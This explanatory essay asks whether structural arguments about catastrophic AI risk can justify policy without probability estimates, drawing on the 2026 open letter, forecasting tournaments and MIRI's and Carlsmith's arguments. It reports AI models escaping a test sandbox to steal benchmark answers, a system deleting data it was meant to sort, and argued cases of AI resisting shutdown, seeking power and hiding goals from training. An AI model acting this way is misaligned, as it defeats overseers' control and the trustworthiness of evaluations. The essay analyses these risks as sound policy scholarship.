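# Can qualitative arguments about long-term catastrophic AI risk justify policy without probability estimates?

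## Can a policy rest on an argument that gives no probability?

Some researchers, company executives and legislators believe that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could cause a catastrophe in which people build systems more capable than themselves, lose control of them, and cannot undo the result. Regulators of aircraft or medicines can usually start from records of how often things go wrong. A government deciding how to respond to this warning has no such record, because a lasting, large-scale loss of control over AI has never happened. The warnings rest mostly on structural arguments, which infer a danger from general features of a situation, such as irreversibility or competition, rather than from measured frequencies. People who accept these arguments still disagree about how likely the catastrophe is and how much weight to give harms that may be decades away.

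In the open letter *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), published on 28 July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies called for government action but gave no probability for the danger they described. The letter has more than 1,200 signers, according to Nolan (2026) in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*. They include Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, and Jakub Pachocki, the chief scientist of OpenAI. They wrote that the companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, that there is "a real risk" of capabilities growing faster than anyone can understand or control, and that competition keeps each company and country from slowing down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing the most advanced AI development. They gave no date for the danger and no estimate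 of what the tools would cost or how well they would work.

An earlier statement proposed no measures at all. In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) announced a one-sentence call to make reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Its signatories included the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and the heads of several AI companies.

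The 2026 letter gives no probability that its signers share, although individual experts have estimates. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group that has long warned of extinction, complained that the signers had softened a disagreement among experts over whether the chance of destroying civilisation is 2–20 percent or above 90 percent. Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, quotes the complaint and partly defends the omission on the grounds that leaving open the full scope of the danger let people sign who agree on preparing but on little else. The number of signatures can't substitute for a shared estimate, because the signers chose themselves and, by a count that Mowshowitz reproduces, made up about 4 percent of the staff of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

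### Risk, uncertainty and ignorance

Most discussions of missing probabilities go back to the economist Frank Knight. In *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit*, Knight (1921) used "risk" for cases in which we know how outcomes are distributed over a group of instances, and "uncertainty" for cases in which we don't, generally because the situation is too unusual to belong to any group. A champagne maker cannot tell which bottle will burst, but a nearly constant share of them does, so he enters the breakage as a cost like wages. Insurers do the same with fires by pooling many buildings. A manufacturer deciding whether to enlarge his factory will still form an estimate, and may express it as a fraction, but unlike the insurer, he has no group of similar cases to base it on.

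Estimates of AI catastrophe resemble the estimate made by Knight's manufacturer. A researcher who puts the chance at 10 percent is reporting a judgment that nobody can check against a hundred other civilisations that built the same machines. That does not make the judgment worthless. Knight thought that people form more or less valid opinions of how good their own and others' judgment is. He also granted that when only a single case is at issue, the difference between measurable risk and unmeasurable uncertainty makes no difference to conduct, because the person turns an opinion into a ratio of successes to trials and acts on it as on any other chance. Critics of purely qualitative argument could well use this concession. The economist Milton Friedman later went further and rejected Knight's distinction altogether, in a passage that Mises Wire quotes.

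Knight also argued that a sensible person hardly ever treats a gamble as wholly isolated, because other gambles will follow and gains may offset losses. He made an exception for decisions that put one's whole fortune or life at stake. Decisions about AI would fall under this exception if a mistake could end humanity, because no later gambles could offset the loss. Even someone who had a probability would then lack one common reason for trusting averages.

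Knight also used the example of an urn to distinguish randomness from ignorance. Two people bet on the colour of a ball drawn from it. One knows that the urn holds three red balls for every black one, so she is unsure only about the draw. The other knows only that both colours are present, so he is also ignorant of the proportions, which he could learn by counting the balls. Knight conceded that if this second person has to bet, he must act as if the chances were equal. Much of the doubt about AI seems to be ignorance that could be removed in a similar way. There is presumably a fact about whether a certain way of training a system produces one that people can control, and research might discover it, though perhaps not in time. A measure that gives researchers more time can therefore have a value that it would not have if the doubt were due only to chance.

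Policy analysts now use a wider term than Knight's, "deep uncertainty". *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty*, a guide from the American research institute RAND, applies it where experts or stakeholders do not know, or cannot agree on, the models of how a system works, the probabilities of its key variables, or the value of the possible outcomes. *Coping with the Wickedness of Public Policy Problems*, a 2016 article on planning, adds disagreement over the system's boundaries. The dispute about AI fits this description fairly well, so agreement on a probability would settle only part of it. The parties differ on whether automated research would speed itself up (a question about the model), on the chance that control would then fail, and on how to compare the benefits of faster progress with the loss of everything.

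A catastrophic risk is a possible event that would kill or harm people on a very large scale. It is existential if the event would end humanity or permanently ruin its prospects. The distinction matters because people can recover and learn from a catastrophe that is not existential.

Expected value is the sum of each outcome's value multiplied by its probability. If a catastrophe would mean a loss of 1,000 units of value, the expected loss is 20 at a probability of 2 percent, 200 at 20 percent and 900 at 90 percent. The expected loss therefore varies forty-five-fold across the range that Soares cites. People who agree on every probability can still disagree about how much to spend, because they may use different discount rates, the yearly rates at which they reduce future losses and gains when comparing them with present ones. A loss of 1,000 fifty years from now counts as about 608 today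 at 1 percent a year and about 228 at 3 percent.

### From a danger to a measure

The argument from a possible catastrophe to a policy needs three kinds of premise:

- Factual premise: unless somebody acts, a catastrophe of a certain kind could happen.
- Value premise: society owes a certain amount of protection against a catastrophe of that kind, up to a certain cost.
- Policy premise: this measure gives that protection and stays within that cost.

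If all three premises hold, society should adopt the measure. This inference is valid even though none of the premises, as stated, contains a probability. Whether anyone should accept the premises is harder to say, and answering that question requires a probability.

Most of the 2026 letter consists of factual premises: research may soon be automatic, control may fail, competition prevents restraint, and the tools for coordinated restraint do not exist. The problem is the word "could", which covers a chance of one in a billion as well as nine in ten. "A real risk" presumably excludes one in a billion, but it sets no minimum probability that a reader could check. Events can support the premise without establishing a probability. Shortly before the letter appeared, as Nolan reports, OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment and entered the systems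 of Hugging Face, another AI company, to steal the answers to a test. This is good evidence that a system can evade the limits its developers set, but it does not show how often an escape would end in a permanent loss of control.

The signers left the value premise almost entirely implicit. They wrote that society "may need the option to buy time", and readers must infer that this option is worth what society would give up for it. The 2023 sentence is nearly all value premise. Instead of a number, it offers a comparison with pandemics and nuclear war, since governments already have some idea how much effort preventing those deserves. The comparison persuades only those who believe either that the probabilities are of roughly the same order or that the size of the harm settles the priority whatever its probability. Someone who holds the second view needs no estimate for AI, but must explain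 why the same rule does not demand great efforts against every disaster that anyone can describe.

Soares argues that policymakers can act without an agreed probability. If engineers disagreed about whether a bridge had a 2–20 percent or a 90 percent chance of collapse, the authorities would close it at once rather than wait for the engineers to agree. He is right that a disagreement need not delay action when every estimate is high enough to justify acting. But his argument still relies on 2 percent as a lower limit, so it does not answer a sceptic who puts the chance of AI catastrophe at one in a million. The analogy also assumes an easy and well-understood remedy, since drivers can take another road. People disagree about what would be lost by halting AI research and whether it has any comparable alternative.

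Those doubts concern the policy premise. Knight wrote that deliberate action requires a "twofold inference" about what the future would be without our interference and what change our action would make in it. Let *p* be the probability of catastrophe without a measure and *q* the probability with it. A structural argument about AI may show that *p* is above zero. But the measure's contribution to safety is *p* − *q*, and the factual premise does not rule out that *q* is as large as *p*, or larger. One of the letter's signers, Danny Sawyer of Google, worried about this. According to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*, he called deliberate pacing extremely difficult and potentially more harmful than helpful, but signed because he thought a planned approach was better than a panicked one.

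Some measures need more support than others. Dean Ball of OpenAI, another signer, said that he did not know whether or when a slowdown might be necessary, but that failing to plan for one would be negligent. This is reasonable to say without a probability, because a plan takes few resources to make, may never be used, and can be abandoned later. In September 2026 the lawmakers behind three state AI safety laws went further. In a letter published by the New York State Assembly (2026), they called on the companies to set up an agreed pacing framework immediately, and described coordinated pacing as "likely the only mechanisms capable of preventing such a catastrophe". They too gave no probability of catastrophe, but their claim compares one policy with all the others and needs its own evidence. By December Amodei was proposing a legal "speed limit" on AI systems that improve their successors,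 one of the principles listed in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026). An argument strong enough to justify Ball's plan may be too weak to justify a binding limit of that kind.

An opponent can also use the same three premises, with a different catastrophe, to argue against a long halt to AI development. A halt could let a less careful country take the lead, or require an international authority with powers that nobody could later take back. Mowshowitz notes that critics cry "international tyranny" even at the preparations for a deal. If "it could happen, and it would be irreversible" is enough to justify a halt, it also seems enough to forbid one. Somebody who wants to act on the danger from AI and dismiss the danger from the halt has to say why the cases differ, for instance because the mechanism is better understood or the evidence is stronger, and that comes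 close to saying that one danger is more probable.

### An illustrative payoff table

A small invented example makes it easier to compare ways of handling the problem. A government can adopt no special rules for advanced AI, adopt conditional safeguards, or impose a long halt. Conditional safeguards allow development to continue but require tests and restrict systems that fail them. The government does not know which of four situations it is in. Higher figures mean better results, all things considered.

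| Situation | No special rules | Conditional safeguards | Long halt |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| AI is safe anyway | 100 | 90 | 20 |
| Safeguards suffice | −1000 | 80 | 20 |
| Only a halt suffices | −1000 | −1000 | 20 |
| The halt is itself disastrous | 100 | 90 | −1000 |

These figures are illustrative, not measured or estimated. The full benefits of AI without a catastrophe count as 100. Safeguards reduce this by 10 when they turn out to be unnecessary and by somewhat more when they are needed. A halt gives up most of the benefits, leaving 20. A catastrophe counts as −1000, whether AI or the halt causes it. In the last situation, AI would have been safe, so the halt causes a catastrophe when there was none to prevent.

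Readers could dispute several of these choices. Someone who thinks extinction is incomparably worse than any other loss will find −1000 far too mild, and someone who expects little from AI will find 100 too high. The table has no row in which the halt and unrestricted AI are both disastrous, and none in which badly designed safeguards make things worse, the possibility that worried Sawyer. It also has no dates, so it doesn't discount future outcomes.

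The structural argument's factual premise corresponds to the claim that the second and third rows are real possibilities, and the opponent's corresponds to the same claim about the fourth. The value premise concerns how far −1000 lies below 100. The policy premise concerns the differences between columns within a row. Compared with no special rules, safeguards are 1,080 units better where they suffice, 10 units worse where AI is safe anyway, and no better where only a halt would work. No column has the highest figure in every row, and every column contains at least one −1000.

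## Why are the probabilities of AI catastrophe disputed?

If the government in the example knew how likely each of the four situations was, it could calculate each option's expected value and choose the highest. Researchers have tried to estimate these probabilities, mostly by asking AI experts and people with good forecasting records. Their estimates of the chance of human extinction by 2100 range from nearly zero to more than 10 percent, and months of debate have hardly narrowed the gap.

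The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor concluded in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024) that governments should not use these probabilities. They accept that people can in principle give a probability for a unique event. But they think that a government must explain why it restricts what people may do, and that a guess expressed as a percentage doesn't explain this. A forecaster could defend the number by pointing to similar past cases, a theory, or a record of good judgment. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that none of these can justify a probability for extinction from AI.

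### Past cases and theories

In forecasting, a reference class is a group of similar past cases, like the one Knight's insurers relied on. Choosing one always takes some judgment, but for car insurance the choice might change the estimate by only about 20 percent. For extinction from AI, people have suggested animal extinctions, the industrial revolution, and accidents that killed many people. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that none of these indicates whether anyone will build an AI far more capable than humans, or lose control of it, which are the main uncertainties.

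A theory can sometimes make up for a lack of past cases. Nobody has recorded an asteroid impact that caused a global catastrophe, but scientists have observed thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate from them to the frequency of large ones. Data from nuclear tests help them calculate how big an impact would raise enough dust to ruin harvests worldwide. Researchers have no comparable theory of AI. Some have estimated how much computing power human-level AI would need by assuming that it must match the human brain's, but Narayanan and Kapoor point out that even a correct estimate would not show whether people could control such an AI.

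Even plentiful data may not help to estimate the probability of an event much larger than any on record. The blogger titotal, in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, describes a list of more than 13,000 terrorist attacks whose death tolls follow a regular curve. Extending the curve to the whole human population gives a chance of about 3 in a billion that a terrorist attack will cause extinction in the next 50 years. The blogger advises against taking this estimate seriously, because the pattern holds over three orders of magnitude and the calculation assumes that it continues for seven more. A slight bend in the curve could make the estimate a thousand times smaller.

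The legal scholar Matthew Tokson (2024), in *Uncertainty, Catastrophic Risk, and AI Regulation*, replied that the parts of an AI catastrophe have precedents even if the whole does not. He proposes estimating each part separately and multiplying the results:

- To judge whether people will build AI that surpasses humans generally, a forecaster can look at fields such as chess and Go where machines already do, and at earlier breakthroughs in AI design.
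- To judge whether such an AI would act against human interests, the forecaster can look at existing systems that did something their developers never wanted. One system trained to sort data quickly deleted all of it.
- To judge whether humanity would then die out, the forecaster can look at species displaced by more capable ones. Since humans came to dominate the Earth's ecosystems, other species have died out at 100 to 1,000 times the historical rate.

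This method shows where two people disagree, but it does not supply the missing frequencies. A list of systems that misbehaved does not give a rate without a count of those that behaved. Earlier cases of one species displacing another differ from AI because no displaced species designed and tested its successor. If a reader thinks any figure from 10 to 90 percent is defensible for each of Tokson's three parts, the product can be anything from 0.1 to about 73 percent.

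Multiplying probabilities also goes wrong if the forecaster ignores how the parts are connected. In titotal's example, the statistician Nate Silver in 2015 gave Donald Trump a 2 percent chance of winning the Republican nomination by assuming a 50 percent chance of surviving each of six stages. Silver later acknowledged that this was far too low. In titotal's view, his most likely mistake was overlooking that a candidate who survives one stage probably becomes more likely to survive the next. The same could be true of AI if the abilities that let a system surpass people also make it harder to control. A forecaster can also make the estimate too high by leaving out a stage at which somebody might have stopped the disaster.

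Tokson's second argument doesn't depend on his arithmetic. Governments regulate pandemics, climate change and genetic modification even though they can only estimate the risks, so he argues that uncertainty alone doesn't justify doing nothing about AI. This seems right, but it leaves open how much governments should do.

### Would a good track record help?

A forecaster without past cases or a theory could still ask to be trusted because earlier forecasts succeeded. Forecasting tournaments measure success with scoring rules. The Brier score is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. The logarithmic score depends on the logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. Both rules reward honest and accurate probabilities on average.

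Narayanan and Kapoor use a thought experiment to show how little forecasting scores reveal about accuracy on rare events. Forecaster F always states the true probability. Forecaster G does the same but never goes below 1 percent, so G gives a one-in-a-million event a one-in-a-hundred chance. The true probabilities of the events they forecast are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Narayanan and Kapoor ask how many forecasts it would take before F almost certainly had the better score.

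The two forecasters differ only on events with a true probability below 1 percent, which make up one event in a hundred. F's expected advantage on those events under the Brier score is at most 0.01², or 0.0001, so its average over all events is on the order of 0.000001. Under the logarithmic score the average advantage is larger, on the order of 0.0001. Luck has a much bigger effect on any single score. Narayanan and Kapoor put the variance at about 0.1, so after *N* forecasts luck still shifts the average by around √(0.1/*N*). With the logarithmic score, luck is as large as F's advantage after ten million forecasts. Making luck clearly smaller than the advantage takes about a hundred million forecasts with the logarithmic score and about a trillion with the Brier score.

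These numbers are so large partly because F and G forecast different events, so chance affects their scores independently. If they forecast the same events, most of the effect of chance would cancel out when their scores were compared, and about 100,000 forecasts would be enough. A test made up only of rare events would need far fewer. Suppose a forecaster gives 1 percent to each of 300 unrelated events whose true probability is one in a million. Almost certainly none of them will happen, whereas if 1 percent were correct, there would be only about a 5 percent chance of seeing none. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore overstate the problem when they call systematic overestimation of rare risks "simply empirically undetectable". But an ordinary track record, made up mostly of everyday questions, would not reveal it, and someone who did well on 300 other rare events might still have no insight into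 AI.

The thought experiment shows that a forecaster could greatly exaggerate small risks without anyone noticing, but G exaggerates by assumption, so it is not evidence that AI forecasters do. Narayanan and Kapoor offer a separate reason to suspect that they do: the logarithmic score gives an infinite penalty to a forecaster who assigns zero probability to an event that then happens, so an unsure forecaster has an incentive to estimate too high. This incentive is weak for forecasts of extinction, because nobody would be left to score them if it happened.

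### What forecasters have estimated

The largest attempt to get careful estimates was the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, run by the Forecasting Research Institute from June to October 2022. Its 169 participants were experts on various threats and "superforecasters", people with a history of accurate forecasts, mainly on short-range political and economic questions. As Hadshar and the institute describe it, participants worked through four stages, revising their forecasts in teams and explaining their reasoning, and the organisers gave prizes for good explanations. Forecasts for dates as far off as 2100 couldn't be checked in time to score them, so the organisers used "reciprocal scoring", in which participants also predicted the other participants' forecasts and earned points for accuracy.

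The tournament's organisers counted a fall in the human population below 5,000 as extinction. The AI experts' median estimate for extinction caused by AI by 2100 was 3 percent, and the middle half of their estimates ranged from 0.25 to 12 percent. The superforecasters' median was 0.38 percent. Their upper quartile was 1 percent, and their lower quartile was too close to zero to distinguish on the graph that Narayanan and Kapoor reproduce. Tokson, relying on a different survey, wrote that a majority of AI experts put the chance of extinction or something equivalent at 10 percent or more. The estimates from the tournament's experts don't support that figure.

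Narayanan and Kapoor were most struck by the reasons participants gave. Hardly any participants used a quantitative model. They argued about whether an AI would bother to kill people in remote places, whether it would look for resources in space instead, and whether it would need to succeed only once. These are reasonable questions, but it is hard to see how they lead to an estimate of 0.38 percent rather than 3 percent.

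How a question is asked can matter even more. titotal quotes another of the institute's results, from a survey of 912 college graduates. When they answered in percentages, their median estimate of the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 was 2 percent. In a follow-up, the researchers first gave people from the same sample examples of unlikely events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and then asked them to answer in the form "1 in X". The median fell to 1 in 30 million, 600,000 times lower. Experts are presumably less suggestible, but no one knows by how much.

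Months of discussion did not bring the tournament participants' views closer together. *Forecasting existential risks* (Karger, 2023) calls this the most puzzling scientific question to come out of the project, because participants had incentives to persuade one another. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) suggests that people look for evidence that confirms what they already think when no result could soon prove them wrong. The participants most worried about AI made especially extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the near future, and they overestimated how worried others were. The same explanation could account for why sceptics didn't change their minds.

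Experts and superforecasters agreed that AI should get the largest share of a small increase in resources, even though their typical estimates differed about eightfold. The organisers had asked them how they would divide an extra $10,000, or the time of 100 new researchers, among different threats to humanity. They didn't ask how much of AI's benefits participants would give up to be safer, and an eightfold difference could well matter to that decision.

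### What the two sides disagree about

In April and May 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute tried again with a smaller group of eleven sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, and eleven experts concerned about AI. The concerned experts came through referrals from the project's funder, Open Philanthropy, and from the effective altruism community, so they do not represent AI experts in general. At the start, the median estimate of the probability of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 was 0.10 percent among the sceptics and 25 percent among the concerned experts. After eight weeks, the medians were 0.12 and 20 percent.

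The sceptics and the concerned participants disagreed despite understanding each other's arguments. Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, and the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant 31. Both groups also thought AI would probably exceed human performance in more than 95 percent of economically relevant mental work by 2100, with median probabilities of 90 percent for the sceptics and 88 percent for the concerned. They disagreed about how soon AI would then be far ahead of humans in everything that matters, how often it would develop dangerous goals, how hard it would be to kill everyone, and how well society would respond. The concerned group expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2045, and the sceptics in 2450. Their estimates of the chance of a wider range of very bad outcomes over the next thousand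 years were fairly close, at 40 percent for the concerned group and 30 percent for the sceptics.

These differences came from different starting points. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned group began with the many large animals that died out after humans arrived. The concerned group was also more willing to trust theoretical arguments with several steps, which the sceptics thought a poor guide to the future. But many sceptics said that real demonstrations of dangerous abilities would change their minds, for instance if METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, found a system that could copy itself and avoid being shut down. The researchers looked for questions whose answers, due by 2030, would bring the groups closer. They expected the answer to one of the best questions to close only about 1.2 of the 22.7 percentage points between a typical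 pair from the two groups.

Much of the disagreement over the probability therefore comes from how far people trust structural arguments. The more convincing someone finds these arguments, the higher the probability they will report. Citing a high probability as further support for the arguments would therefore count the same evidence twice.

### The newest estimates

*Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives the newest figures on catastrophe, from a regular panel of experts surveyed by the Forecasting Research Institute. The panel answered between 19 May and 10 June 2026, before OpenAI disclosed the break-in at Hugging Face. The institute asked about an AI-related catastrophe in which more than 10 percent of people die within five years, which is close to the tournament's definition of a catastrophe but far short of extinction. It also asked for separate estimates under slow progress, in which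 AI is only a capable assistant by 2030, and rapid progress, in which AI by then matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical tasks.

| Median estimate of an AI catastrophe | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Superforecasters, 2022 | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| AI experts, 2022 | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| Experts, 2026, slow progress | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Experts, 2026, rapid progress | 1% | 5% | 10% |

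The table doesn't establish a trend, because the 2026 panel answered under assumptions that the 2022 participants did not have to make. The fivefold difference between the last two rows by 2100 suggests that a good part of the uncertainty about catastrophe is uncertainty about how fast AI will advance, which people can at least observe as it happens.

Other surveys seem to give much higher probabilities because they use the word "catastrophe" for much smaller events. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that 272 experts, questioned over three rounds in late 2025, judged 18 of 24 AI risks more than 10 percent likely to have catastrophic outcomes within five years if nothing changes. Michael Noetel, in a University of Queensland announcement (2026), summarized this as at least a 10 percent probability of catastrophe from AI. The survey counts an outcome as catastrophic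 if it causes at least a million deaths or a financial loss of at least $100 billion, even if nobody dies. By comparison, a definition that requires the deaths of a tenth of the world's population sets the threshold at more than 800 million deaths.

Superforecasters are sometimes more worried than experts. When the Forecasting Research Institute asked about an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion in damage by 2050, the superforecasters' median was 70 percent and the experts' was 62 percent. Superforecasters in the 2022 tournament did, however, doubt that AI would kill a large part of humanity. A politician who hears that experts expect a catastrophe therefore needs to find out what they mean by the word before asking how likely it is.

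### Does unreliability favour low estimates?

Narayanan and Kapoor think the published estimates are probably too high. They argue that people who believe AI will transform the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and that people who fear extinction are more likely to take up forecasting. In some circles, a high estimate has also become a sign of commitment. If anyone uses the estimates at all, Narayanan and Kapoor would prefer the superforecasters' lower ones, because past research found that trained forecasters do better than specialists.

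Later evidence makes that preference harder to defend. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* compares forecasts with outcomes for the 38 of the tournament's 172 questions whose answers are now known. Superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate overall, but both underestimated progress in AI, superforecasters more so. On four AI benchmarks, superforecasters had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7 percent, and experts had given them 24.6 percent. AI reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, and superforecasters had put the probability of this happening by then at 2.3 percent. This does not prove that their estimates of catastrophe are too low, since AI can progress quickly without causing a disaster. The institute also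 found no significant correlation between accuracy on the short-range questions and estimates of long-range risk, so neither the more worried nor the less worried forecasters can yet settle the dispute by claiming a better record.

Narayanan and Kapoor know that forecasters could also underestimate the risk. They set aside the reasons this might happen because they think anyone who wants the state to restrict people's freedom has to justify the estimate behind the restriction. This is a claim about who should bear the burden of proof. Unreliable forecasts should be ignored, but neither their unreliability nor the burden of proof is a reason to believe that the true probability is low.

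One reader made a similar point in reply to Narayanan and Kapoor's essay. If the forecasts are too unreliable to justify restricting AI, the reader asked, how can they be confident that restrictions are unnecessary and would probably raise the risk? Narayanan and Kapoor recommend policies that do more good than harm even if the danger is negligible. The reader agreed with this standard but thought the policies should also do more good than harm if the danger is great.

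Forecasters defend stated probabilities partly by arguing that such judgments are unavoidable. Ezra Karger, the research director of the Forecasting Research Institute, told 80,000 Hours that policy disagreements become much harder to discuss without a set of probabilities to refer to (*Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*). "Negligible" and "serious" also express judgments of likelihood, and they are as vague as the "real risk" in the open letter. When Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, gave a 15 percent chance of doom, she described herself as an optimist. Narayanan and Kapoor use this example to show that numbers fail to communicate, but without the number nobody would have known how likely she thought doom was.

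## What can structural arguments show without numbers?

People who trust structural arguments tend to give higher probabilities of catastrophe than people who don't, so the arguments themselves are worth examining. The four that matter most for AI start from repeated exposure to a small danger, mistakes that nobody can undo, the goals that very capable systems might have, and a gradual loss of human influence. Each combines a widely accepted premise with a widely disputed one.

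### Repeated exposure

A small risk becomes a large one if people face it for long enough. Suppose the chance of an existential catastrophe is 0.1 percent every year. The chance of surviving 1,000 years is then 0.999 to the power of 1,000, or about 37 percent, so the chance of catastrophe is about 63 percent. Any yearly chance above zero, if it stays constant, eventually makes catastrophe almost certain, so the argument seems to work without a probability estimate.

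The argument assumes that the hazard, which is the chance of catastrophe in a given year if none has happened yet, stays constant. When yearly hazards are small, the probability of catastrophe over a period is about 1 − e^(−*H*), where *H* is the sum of the hazards in that period. If the hazard is constant, *H* grows without limit, so the probability approaches 1. But if the hazard starts at 0.1 percent and declines smoothly, halving every 50 years, *H* never exceeds 0.001 × 50 / ln 2, or about 0.072, so the probability of catastrophe over all time is only about 7 percent.

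A falling hazard does not always keep *H* bounded, however. If the hazard after *t* years is 0.1 percent × 50/(50 + *t*), each halving takes twice as long as the one before, and *H* again grows without limit, though very slowly.

| Illustrative hazard, starting at 0.1% a year | Over 100 years | Over 1,000 years | Over all time |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Stays constant | 9.5% | 63% | 100% |
| Halves every 50 years | 5.3% | 7% | 7% |
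| Halves ever more slowly | 5.3% | 14% | 100% |

The two declining hazards give almost the same chance of catastrophe over the first century, but over all time one gives a 7 percent chance and the other makes catastrophe certain. A society that had survived for a hundred years could not tell from its own history which hazard it faced. The starting level also matters. A hazard that begins at 1 percent and halves every 50 years gives a 51 percent chance of catastrophe over all time. Anyone who uses the exposure argument therefore needs to forecast the hazard over centuries, and that forecast is no easier to defend than a probability of catastrophe.

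In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, a report for Open Philanthropy, Carlsmith (2021) gives some reasons to expect the hazard from AI to fall. Serious failures could lead to product recalls, new laws and international agreements. Nuclear accidents reduced the use of nuclear power in countries such as the United States, and he thinks he would have predicted in 1950 that nuclear weapons would spread further than they have. But he also describes how efforts to correct problems could fail. AI might improve too quickly for people to learn from its failures, careful developers might lose business to careless ones, and a system might behave well until nobody could stop it.

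Even without an estimate, the exposure argument supports the conclusion that lasting safety requires the hazard to keep falling fast, not just to stay low. The argument is a weaker reason for temporary measures than it looks. If the hazard is constant, ten years free of danger only postpone the catastrophe by ten years on average. If the hazard is halving every 50 years anyway, ten safe years at the start permanently reduce the total risk from 7.0 to 6.1 percent.

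### Irreversibility

Engineers usually make a technology safe by letting it fail, finding out why, and fixing it. *The Problem*, an essay by members of Soares's organisation, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), argues that this method will stop working once a failure could kill everyone. Its premises are that some AI failures would be impossible to recover from and that developers will not learn enough from smaller failures beforehand.

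If an existential catastrophe is possible, the premise about recovery is true by definition. MIRI and Carlsmith disagree about what developers can learn from smaller failures. MIRI expects that many problems with very capable systems won't show up in weaker ones, so developers would have to solve them on the first try that matters. Its essay compares learning from weaker systems to testing whether someone would abuse real power by giving them power in a board game while they know you are watching. Carlsmith thinks there may well be smaller failures, such as AI systems stealing money or seizing infrastructure, that people get under control before anything irreparable happens.

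They disagree about how closely small failures resemble large ones. Nobody could correct a mistake about this after an irreversible catastrophe. That is a good reason to look for evidence early, but it doesn't make MIRI's expectation any more likely to be true.

Another structural argument concerns timing. Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen (2025), in *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance*, point out that damage can spread through connected systems, as when a power cut disables the internet, which causes further power cuts. By the time regulators understand such a failure, it may be too late to stop it. They compare this with a pandemic, in which lockdowns work best at the start, when people know least about the disease. The comparison shows that waiting for complete information can be a mistake. But health authorities know from earlier epidemics roughly how diseases spread, while AI regulators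 have no comparable experience for judging which early warnings justify a response as drastic as a lockdown.

### Misdirected goals

Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, made the best-known case for extinction from AI in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. According to AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025), they hold that one prediction is easy even though the details are not: by default, people who build superhuman AI will lose control of it. The MIRI essay, which they helped to write, argues for a similar conclusion in four steps:

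- AI will not stop at the human level. AlphaGo Zero, a program that plays the board game Go, went from knowing nothing about the game to surpassing every human player in three days.
- A system that can complete long and difficult tasks will pursue goals persistently, because such tasks require it. The chess program Stockfish changes its plans whenever its opponent blocks them, but nothing makes it stop playing to win.
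- Developers cannot reliably choose those goals, because training shapes a system's behaviour without revealing what produces it. Natural selection favoured humans who passed on their genes, but it left them with a taste for sugar and fat that now draws them to junk food.
- A very capable system with the wrong goals would resist being shut down or changed, and would try to gain resources, because almost any goal is easier to reach that way.

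MIRI's research leaders put the chance of extinction above 90 percent unless governments intervene aggressively and soon. It's not obvious how four qualitative steps can support such a high figure. *The problem* (2025), the version posted on the forum LessWrong, gives part of the answer. It argues that most goals a superintelligent AI could have would be very bad for people, so ignorance of its goals is no reason for optimism. This would yield a high probability if training picked goals more or less at random, but developers don't pick at random, and MIRI accepts that modern training is much less random than natural selection. Carlsmith thinks that training systems hard against visible attempts to gain power might help a lot. MIRI replies that training against dangerous thoughts may only hide them. Counting possible goals can't settle this disagreement, which depends on how training works.

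Reviewers also found gaps between the steps of the book's argument. In *If someone builds it, will everyone die?*, published in The Argument, a reviewer who agrees with about half of what Yudkowsky and Soares say counted two unstated premises besides the three they defend, and thought the book proved "a fair bit less than what it states". A review in Lawfare identified three questions the book left open: how hard it is to make a system pursue what its developers intend (alignment), whether a misaligned AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity, and what will happen before anyone builds the first superhuman system.

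Carlsmith had already divided a similar argument into six premises and given each a probability, assuming the earlier premises were true. His argument concerns systems that make plans, understand how power works, and outperform the best humans at some tasks that confer power, such as scientific research or military strategy.

| Premise, for the period up to 2070 | Carlsmith's probability |
|---|---:|
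| It becomes possible and affordable to build such systems | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% |
| Safe ones are much harder to build than dangerous ones that still look attractive to use | 40% |
| Some of them seek power in unintended ways and do more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

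Multiplying Carlsmith's probabilities for the premises gives about 5 percent. He raised his total to more than 10 percent in 2022, and he never treated it as precise. When he tried low and high estimates for each premise, the total ranged from about 1 to about 40 percent, and he said his best guess moved between 1 and 10 percent depending on his mood.

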